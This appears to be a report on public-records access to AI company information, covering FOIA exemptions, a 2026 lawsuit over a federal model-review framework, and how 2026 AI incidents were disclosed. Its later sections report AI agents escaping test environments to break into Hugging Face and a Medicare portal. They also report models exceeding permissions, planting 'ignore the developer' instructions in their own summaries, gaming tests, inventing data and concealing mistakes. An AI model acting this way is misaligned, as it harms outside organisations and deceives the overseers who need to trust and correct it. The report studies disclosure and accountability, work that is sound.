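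For-profit companies can face public-records claims when they take over a government's work. In the Vermont Superior Court's *Prison Legal News v. Corrections Corporation of America* (2014), a judge refused to dismiss a magazine's suit for records from a company that held Vermont prisoners in other states. Press-freedom groups later made a broader argument to the state's Supreme Court, asking that the law cover private bodies "when and to the extent" that they act for the government, according to the New England First Amendment Coalition's *Vt. Public Records Act Covers Private Companies Providing Essential Gov’t Services*. On that reasoning, a company whose model decided who received a state benefit might have to disclose records of those decisions, but the law would still not cover an accident during training.

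Some judges are wary of extending public-records laws to private bodies. Ohio's courts presume that a private body is not covered unless the requester shows otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. Florida's statute expressly includes private entities, but the state's Supreme Court has read it to exclude firms that merely provide professional services to government.

### Private biology laboratories

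These rules apply regardless of what a laboratory studies. If a worker at a biotech firm caught Brucella, a request to the firm for its e-mails would fail for the same reason as a request to an AI company.

The duty to provide biosafety committee minutes has a similar limit. The NIH Guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and they cover all such research there, whoever pays for it. Some other funders require compliance with the guidelines as a condition of their grants. A company that takes none of this money may follow them voluntarily, but it does not have to give anyone its minutes. The select agent rules do apply to private laboratories, but they cover only listed pathogens and toxins, and federal law bars the agencies that receive the reports from releasing them.

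A private laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, operated beyond the reach of both sets of rules. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse and found the laboratory inside. According to a November 2023 report by the House select committee on China, it belonged to Prestige Biotech, a company registered in Nevada with no licence to do business in California. Officials found nearly 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labelled as pathogens such as HIV and the virus that causes Covid-19. Federal prosecutors later charged the man who ran the business with selling misbranded test kits and lying to the FDA.

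It is still uncertain how dangerous the laboratory was. CDC inspectors reported no select agents, but they relied on the labels, and the committee criticised the agency for refusing to test the samples. Nobody can now say what was in the vials that were unlabelled or labelled in code.

Before Harper's visit, a watchdog with the Sunshine Project's skills would have had nowhere to send a request. The company was not on the list of institutions with NIH-registered biosafety committees, the kind of list a watchdog would work through, and it could have ignored any letter. The visit came about because an official spotted a hose. Afterward, the city, the county and the CDC, all subject to public-records laws, had their own inspection notes and correspondence. Public officials had obtained information, as *Forsham* requires.

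Reedley was an extreme case, and most private laboratories operate lawfully. But a licensed, well-run firm has no more duty to answer a public-records request than Prestige Biotech had.

### What is different about AI

In biology, state universities and federal agencies run many of the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so public-records laws reach much of the work, and NIH funding extends some duties to private universities. In AI, companies train nearly all of the most capable models, so public-records laws don't reach most of the work that people worry about. A state university's computer science department must answer records requests, but an accident with a frontier model is unlikely to happen there.

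Frontier developers also take little grant money, and the government usually attaches duties to private research through grants. AI doesn't have an equivalent of the biosafety committee either. A developer may have an internal safety board that keeps careful minutes, but no funder or regulator requires the company to release them to the public on request.

Accidental discovery may also be rarer at AI companies. At Texas A&M, a student fell ill and doctors diagnosed Brucella. In Reedley, a passing official noticed the hose. If an AI system escaped its controls during training and harmed nobody outside the company, a doctor or building inspector would have nothing to notice.

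### Whether records laws should cover companies

The main argument for leaving companies out is that these laws exist to let the public scrutinize government. Congress passed FOIA "to open agency action to the light of public scrutiny", a phrase quoted in *Tax Analysts*. People have a claim on the government's files because the government acts in their name, spends their taxes and can coerce them. The Supreme Court of Texas saw little sign that legislators had meant open-records laws to "pry open the sensitive records of private entities" or to help private parties gather evidence against each other. A law that let anyone demand any company's e-mails would help its competitors and people with a grudge against it.

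Companies can also argue that accident files contain trade secrets, and that a file on how a model got around its controls could help someone do the same. These concerns are real, but they are weaker grounds for leaving companies out of the law altogether. Public laboratories have the same concerns, and the law handles them through exemptions. Texas Tech withheld research that might have commercial value, and Texas A&M withheld passages about where it stored dangerous agents, but both remained subject to the law. With an exemption, someone other than the holder reviews the decision to withhold.

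Critics of the current limits of records laws often start with the work that companies now do for governments. *Transparency on Trial* (2018), a law review article, says legislators wrote these laws when the public and private sectors were easier to tell apart, and that governments contracted out only a few kinds of work until the mid-1980s. Columbia Journalism Review's *Corporate Control of Public Information* (2023), by the general counsel of the Center for Investigative Reporting, describes companies that take on the role of a local government and then bind actual officials to secrecy. It cites *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held a company that owned a whole town to the same free speech rules as a town government.

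This is a good argument for covering prison contractors, and perhaps AI companies when they do an agency's work. It does little to help someone who wants to know about a training accident, because companies didn't take over commercial model development from the government.

Ownership is a sensible test for whether citizens are entitled to watch their government, but a poor guide to how much danger a laboratory poses to them. If *Coxiella* escaped from a private building in Texas, the neighbours would be in as much danger as if it had escaped from Texas A&M, but only the university would have to hand over its e-mails. An AI system that damaged the computers of people who never dealt with its developer would harm them just as much whether the developer was public or private.

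Still, the argument from risk justifies a much narrower right of access than FOIA. It supports access to records about the risk, such as those showing what went wrong, who was exposed and what the company changed, but not to the rest of the company's files. Chemical plants and car makers also put strangers at risk, and few people think anyone should be able to read all their correspondence.

A full extension would also have to overcome a poor record in Congress. The majority in *Forsham* noted that by 1980, members had introduced bills to bring federal grant recipients under FOIA in five successive Congresses and none had got out of committee, even though those recipients were spending public money.

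## Requesting AI company records from government agencies

A requester can use a public-records law to get an AI company's records only if a government agency holds a copy, and the agency may then claim an exemption.

In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors the executive branch, asked four federal bodies for records of their dealings with AI companies and then sued the four bodies. The records concern the government's rules for releasing models, not an accident, but a request to an agency for a company's accident report would face the same exemptions.

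### The executive order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified testing method for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and to write a voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release. Participating developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model, and selected "trusted partners" would then receive it before the public. The order also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities together. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, but didn't name the companies taking part or publish their terms.

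The order says it does not impose mandatory licensing of AI models. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that companies may feel obliged to take part anyway, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny. They had just seen the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, give Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June to comply with a directive. Public access to two of the company's models then stopped worldwide. At first only trusted partners regained access to one of the two, Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted its controls on both models on 30 June.

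On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it, saying that just because things were unclassified didn't mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, and that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

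Some of the framework leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art". People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not attended a briefing knew so little about the framework that they might decide not to take part.

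### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. The first two belong to the Executive Office of the President, but both have their own FOIA procedures.

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) lists six categories of record. It asks for the full text of the framework, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE and, for both, the companies involved and the legal authority. It also asks for the search terms and tracking sheets that staff used in handling the request, which could later help Protect Democracy show that a search had missed something.

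FOIA lets a group whose main work is informing the public ask for faster treatment if the matter is urgent, and the agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, describes how the four bodies had responded by 1 September:

- ONCD wrote on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". It did not rule on urgency, so Protect Democracy treated the letter as a refusal and appealed the next day.
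- The Office of Science and Technology Policy said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so El-Mallawany, the Protect Democracy lawyer who had sent it, pasted the text into an e-mail on 25 August.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury had not even acknowledged the request.

ONCD's complaint about resources was plausible, since it reported a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, although only 13 new ones had arrived (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Its proposed FOIA rules also exclude attachments, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Director Outlines Basic FOIA and Privacy Rules*, so it is safest to put the whole request in the body of an e-mail or use the government's FOIA website.

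Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to order the four bodies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records and a Vaughn index by 30 September. It chose the later date because a cybersecurity law that protects companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE was due to expire that day, and Congress had to decide whether to extend it. Protect Democracy also argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that developers were continually putting new models through the review, so a ruling months later would come too late to inform decisions about them.

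On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclosed the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

In doing so, it gave up its request for the names of all companies that had joined either programme, or that officials had invited or considered. In return, it could expect a quicker search and fewer arguments about scope.

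### What the government withheld

ONCD answered for all four bodies on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request. The bodies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and released none, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Protect Democracy posted ONCD's letter and Vaughn index online. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, summarises both documents in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

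| Record | Amount | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 record, 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | 1 (national security), 3 (other statutes), 5 (internal deliberation) |
| A draft of the executive order, with discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 1 record, 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| E-mails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before release | 28 records, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

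By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims, so they remain the government's view of what the law allows.

### The national security claim

In its letter, the government claims that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security". That wording falls between the standards for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), so it does not show which level the government is claiming. Yet in August the White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified, and Protect Democracy points out that the executive order called for a classified testing method but not a classified framework.

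Officials may have written parts of the classified method into the seven pages, or they may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official taking part in or directing the decision. If that happened here, Protect Democracy can ask the court to check whether they followed the procedure.

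The White House's general justification for secrecy is that some aspects of the evaluations must be kept confidential and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This is a fair reason for withholding the tests. A developer that knew which capabilities triggered a review could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what American officials fear most.

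Protect Democracy replies that it asked for the procedure, the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing who gets early access, not the tests or the thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in a letter to the President on 9 September urging him to publish the framework. Some senators had also written to the administration, asking it to explain the process and standards behind its limits on access to models. Their letter, published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

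The critics have the better argument about the rules for joining the voluntary programme. Several competing companies have already seen the framework, and it's hard to see how publishing those rules could do grave damage. The critics' argument is weaker for any passage that describes what the tests measure. Judges usually defer to sworn statements about national security, but a judge could still order the release of the other passages.

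The government also claims Exemption 5 for the framework. This exemption includes a privilege for drafts and advice, which fits a finished document poorly, and a broader privilege for the President's communications. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on development aid. The judge rejected the presidential privilege because officials had circulated the directive widely as policy. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument because officials have shown the framework to companies, but it would first have to defeat the claim that the framework is classified.

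Exemption 5 is a stronger ground for withholding the draft order, because it exists to protect documents such as drafts with lawyers' comments. A requester who wants to know the legal basis for a programme should also ask for final legal opinions. The American Society of Access Professionals (2025) describes a 2024 ruling that the Office of Legal Counsel must disclose its formal opinions resolving disputes between agencies, because FOIA is meant to prevent "secret law". The government's appeal was still pending in March 2025.

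### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 is likely to matter most in requests for an AI company's own documents. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use.

The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps every year, and the department refused to say. Courts had long held that a company's information was confidential only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. After a trial, the district court found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them. A trade association for grocers took the case to the Supreme Court.

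The Court rejected the requirement of substantial harm by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has received it under an assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions. The Court left open whether information can lose its protection if the government never promised to keep it private. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three justices, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

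How closely a company guards its records therefore matters much more than it used to. A frontier developer meets the first condition if it marks its accident reports confidential and shows them to few people. An agency can meet the second by promising confidentiality when it asks for the reports. ONCD's proposed rules would let companies label what they submit as confidential under Exemption 4, and the label would normally expire after ten years.

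The change matters most for papers that a company must file. For papers handed over voluntarily, the federal appeals court in Washington had adopted a similar test in 1992. In that case, a watchdog group had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports on events at nuclear plants, which an industry body had written and voluntarily shared with the commission. The court ruled that the commission could withhold them if the industry body did not customarily release such reports. The case is a close parallel to AI because developers' reports to federal testers have also been largely voluntary.

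Requesters still have some arguments. Under a 2016 rule, too recent to apply to the Argus Leader's request, an agency must foresee harm from disclosure to withhold a record. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that under Exemption 4 this must be harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which restores part of the old test. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow that ruling.

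Exemption 4 also covers only commercial or financial information that came from outside the government, and the e-mails about trusted partners came from officials. The government argues that the names derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. Customer lists are a standard example of confidential information, but the government decides which customers may use a model early. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that the Bureau of Prisons had not shown that the names of companies that supplied it with an execution drug were commercial information. Protect Democracy can rely on that ruling, although the government can reply that a customer list is more plainly commercial than a supplier's name.

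### Cybersecurity law as a second ground

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share are also exempt from FOIA and state records laws, and federal officials have no discretion to release them. Congress wanted companies to warn the government about attacks without fear of lawsuits or publicity.

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of getting around a security control. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat. A framework for reviewing models does not fit easily into either definition, nor does a list of approved customers. The government will have to explain to the judge how these records are linked to the definitions.

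An accident report could easily fall under the act's protection. If a company told GOLD EAGLE that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, its account of how they did so would describe a way around a security control. The ban on release would then apply whether or not publication would hurt the company. Waiting for the act to expire wouldn't help a requester, because information that companies shared while it was in force would stay protected.

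The ban does not obviously cover everything about such an incident. The date of the company's report, the agency's decision not to act on it, and a letter to a senator are not threat indicators, so requesting them separately gives the agency less reason to withhold the whole file.

### Requests to AI testing bodies

The federal office most likely to hold technical documents from AI companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, some of them before release. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not publish their text.

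CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. Sen. Budd's office (2026) published his letter asking about the reported halt. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI was still publishing no research in November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director.

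Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. FOIA covers the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not the President's immediate staff in the White House Office. Copies that the centre's staff keep at the Commerce Department remain agency records even if they also send copies elsewhere, so the department is the best place to send a request.

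A request for the testing agreements would be more likely to succeed than one for test results. Both sides negotiate an agreement, so the department could not easily claim that every clause came from the company, though it could still withhold details such as how much access the company gives to an unreleased model. Test results would contain information about the company's product, and the department could also withhold drafts as internal deliberation.

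Results for foreign models may be easier to obtain. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on manipulated content in Chinese models. If CAISI tested a model that anyone can download, Exemption 4 would be hard to apply because no company gave CAISI the model in confidence. The government would more likely refuse on national security grounds.

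The UK AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, is part of a government department, so anyone in the world can send it a request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Before British officials can withhold information because its release would harm a company's commercial interests, they must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. American officials do not have to do this under Exemption 4. The British act does not require this weighing for information from the intelligence agencies or for information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence. A company that shares its test results under a confidentiality agreement would probably rely on the breach-of-confidence exemption. A request for the institute's own correspondence, or for a list of the companies with which it has agreements, has a better chance than one for what a company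 told it about a model.

### What a requester can still learn

Protect Democracy obtained none of the records it requested, but the Vaughn index gave it facts that the government had not published. The framework is a seven-page document with a title and a date, so later requesters can ask for it, its drafts and the messages sent with it.

By 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling labs which partners could have early access, so they were making these choices before they had finished writing the rules. They were still making such choices on 17 September, while the lawsuit was under way.

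The government's only record on the legal authority for the two programmes is a draft written nine days before the President signed the order. That suggests the search found no final legal opinion on either programme. The index also contains no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. Either the government never gave companies written terms or the search missed them. Protect Democracy can ask the court to decide whether the search was adequate.

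Sending the same request to several agencies often helps, because one may release what others withhold. American Oversight, another watchdog group, asked multiple agencies for records about the data company Palantir. By the time the group sued, only the Internal Revenue Service had released anything, an interim response of 619 pages, according to Law & Crime's *Trump admin violating FOIA by refusing to release documents about Palantir*. As with select agent records, a legislative aide can also ask for what an agency withholds from the public.

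Someone investigating an accident at an AI company can ask an agency for all its correspondence with that company in the weeks after the accident. Even if the agency withholds all of it, an index of the withheld records might show that the company told the government about the accident, and when. On some national security matters, however, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist. The request also won't help if the company told no agency, or reported the accident only to California, which exempts such reports from its records law.

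## Incidents made public by AI companies and by those they affect

The public learned about the main AI accidents of 2026 without a records request. Some companies published accounts of their own accidents. In other cases, a victim or a news agency disclosed the accident first, and the company then confirmed its involvement.

### How the 2026 incidents came out

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which AI model the agents used.

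The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the isolated test environment and searched other companies' servers for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face had told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

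According to OpenAI's account, as early as late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, stresses that the company recognised its role only after Hugging Face had gone public. The dates support this, but OpenAI credits its own alert, and it is unclear whether staff would have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement.

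Early on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in apparently went unnoticed in Australia at the time. OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of past model activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had logged it by 12 August. On 10 September the team e-mailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there did not see the message until the following afternoon. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the intrusion two weeks after the e-mail.

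Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates of OpenAI's log entry and its e-mail. The article draws on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages, which Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament in November after a senator asked for them. Parliament could obtain one side of the correspondence because the victim was a public body.

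The e-mail to Services Australia was also more specific than OpenAI's statement to the press. It said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but not the test file. Neither statement suggests serious harm, and the deputy prime minister called the effect "relatively minor".

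Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package service RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

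A dash in the table marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Company aware | Victim or authorities told | Public told | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July, though Hugging Face had already found the attack | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The prime minister |
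| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Spring | Before Reuters' report | — | Early September | Reuters |

### How long disclosure took

Texas A&M took 14 months to tell the federal regulator about its Brucella infection. The AI cases came out faster.

| Case | From event to telling the victim or regulator | From event to telling the public |
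|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 days | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Australian Medicare portal | 83 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | — | 3 to 4 months |
| Oldest of six cases that OpenAI published in September | — | About 11 months |
| Brucella at Texas A&M | 14 months | 14 months |

These intervals include time when the company did not know what its models had done. A fairer count for the Medicare breach starts with the log entry of 12 August. Counting from then, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the victim, and the news took at least 43 to become public. OpenAI would also have missed a seven-day deadline like the one Texas A&M missed.

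The Australian government added to the delay by taking nine days to get OpenAI's e-mail to the prime minister's office. The tabled messages show that officials worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used a public mailbox. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that he called this way of notifying the government unacceptable.

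Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

Any such median probably makes disclosure look faster than it is, because a delay can be calculated only for incidents that have become public. Nobody knows how many incidents from 2025 and 2026 are still unknown to outsiders. The Brucella figure has the opposite bias, since it comes from a single case that became notorious partly because the university stayed silent for so long.

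### OpenAI's reporting process

The wiki episode led OpenAI to set rules for what it would publish. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it had treated misalignment, behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, "largely as a research question". Such findings went into research publications such as system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks.

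On 16 September OpenAI published six further cases and a procedure for future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the cases:

- An unreleased model of the Astra family, OpenAI's most advanced line, put instructions into the summaries that it kept of its own work, including an order to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 altered summaries.
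- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable e-mail accounts, and then made up earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal software store.
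- A group of agents uploaded a workbook to public sites, although their instructions allowed only local files.

Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving third parties, take longer. The company may issue an early notice but delay the details because of legal duties, security concerns or the need to let a victim fix a flaw.

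Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that a case can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern. Most accident rules set a higher threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but companies report them to officials, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

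Outsiders can check very little about how OpenAI applies the procedure. They can see when a report appears, but only the company can tell them when an employee flagged the case, so they cannot verify that the company met its deadline. They cannot count the cases that reviewers rejected or see why one went on the slow track. Employees whose colleagues overrule them can appeal only to senior leadership. OpenAI says the six reports are not a full list and do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so readers cannot use them to tell whether its models are getting safer.

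The Medicare breach shows how much the slow track can leave out. It was not among the six cases OpenAI published, though OpenAI had logged it five weeks earlier and e-mailed Services Australia six days earlier. There was a good reason to wait, because Services Australia was still checking and repairing the portal, and publishing the flaw could have invited other attacks. But a reader of OpenAI's reports that day would not have known that one of its agents had broken into a government system.

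### What securities law adds

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish certain information for investors, and anyone can read it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, adopted one on cybersecurity incidents in 2023. A listed company must disclose such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances.

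The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The rule applies to Meta, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, because their shares trade publicly. OpenAI was private when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows* refers to rumours that OpenAI was planning to list its shares. Listing would bring it, or any other private developer, under the SEC's rules.

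The rule can produce a useful report when an accident exposes customers' data. On 11 May 2026 CB Financial Services, the parent of a small bank, reported that the use of an unauthorised AI application had disclosed customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers. The company judged the accident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, although it did not disrupt the bank and the company expected no material effect on its finances.

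The accidents at AI companies fit the rule less well, because materiality depends on what matters to investors. A break-in at a statistics portal may matter a great deal to the government running it and cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars almost nothing. If an AI model deceived its developers during training, the company might have no breach to report. State data-breach laws would not fill the gap either, since they apply only when certain personal information gets out.

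*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), a paper by two independent researchers, measures how often AI incidents appear in company filings. The researchers took the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on media reports, and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the 12 months after each incident.

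| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, without a specific account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven disclosures came from four companies. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million after it shut down a business that bought and sold houses using an algorithm. General Motors made three of the disclosures, including one linked to a $478 million adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car business. The others came from Meta and Tesla and involved legal proceedings. None of the seven appeared under the SEC's cybersecurity item.

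Investors could learn little from the general language. Only 84 of the 278 incidents in that group had a filing that mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm involved. No filing disclosed any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors.

Chincholikar and Chawla do not claim that the companies broke the law, since many of the incidents may have been immaterial. Their count of positive cases is small and uncertain. A second person who classified a sample disagreed about all three incidents in the legal-consequence group, so the true total could be as low as five. The main result held up under other checks, including a full reading of the filings for 40 supposedly undisclosed incidents, which found no missed disclosure.

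Two limits matter more for someone investigating an AI company. The researchers excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private, so the study does not show how private developers behave. Because they started from incidents that were already public, they also could not tell whether filings ever reveal one that nobody knew about. For an outsider, filings are therefore most useful for learning what a known accident cost and which lawsuits followed.

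The SEC could ask companies to disclose more. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, with examples such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers. That would help investors in listed companies, but a model's escape from a test environment would still not clearly qualify if it harmed no customers.

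### Whether to rely on companies' own accounts

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, defends voluntary disclosure by arguing that no industry-wide standard exists and that publishing cases can help regulators write one. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for his position. OpenAI went public one day after tracing the attack to its agents, sooner than the SEC's rule would have required if it had applied.

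The company also published embarrassing facts about itself. In its August account, it admitted that staff had missed warnings in May. It said that the monitoring it had since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that it had not run such monitoring on the tests involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has further sections on its security failures and planned repairs.

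No regulator had demanded this level of detail, and much of it could help other developers. OpenAI reported, for example, that its models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. This suggests that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating, so another company could look for the same problem in its own tests. Texas A&M's biosafety minutes give far less detail about the causes of an accident.

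A compulsory report might well have been less detailed. Companies that expect a penalty have reason to let their lawyers write the account and admit as little as the law allows. A company that publishes voluntarily also doesn't have to wait until an event fits a legal category.

But the Hugging Face case was unusually hard to keep quiet, because the company had its own logs, had already announced the attack and had called in law enforcement. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided reporters' questions the day before. Five days later Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised its cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face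 breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's full account came out on 26 August, together with a separate one by outside investigators. The pressure makes it hard to tell how much OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

The main objection to voluntary disclosure is that the company decides what others see. In the wiki case, nobody was looking after the site, and OpenAI decided the episode was not the kind of thing it disclosed. The company's reasons may have been sincere, since its agents had caused no obvious harm, but outsiders had no chance to disagree until Reuters published the story.

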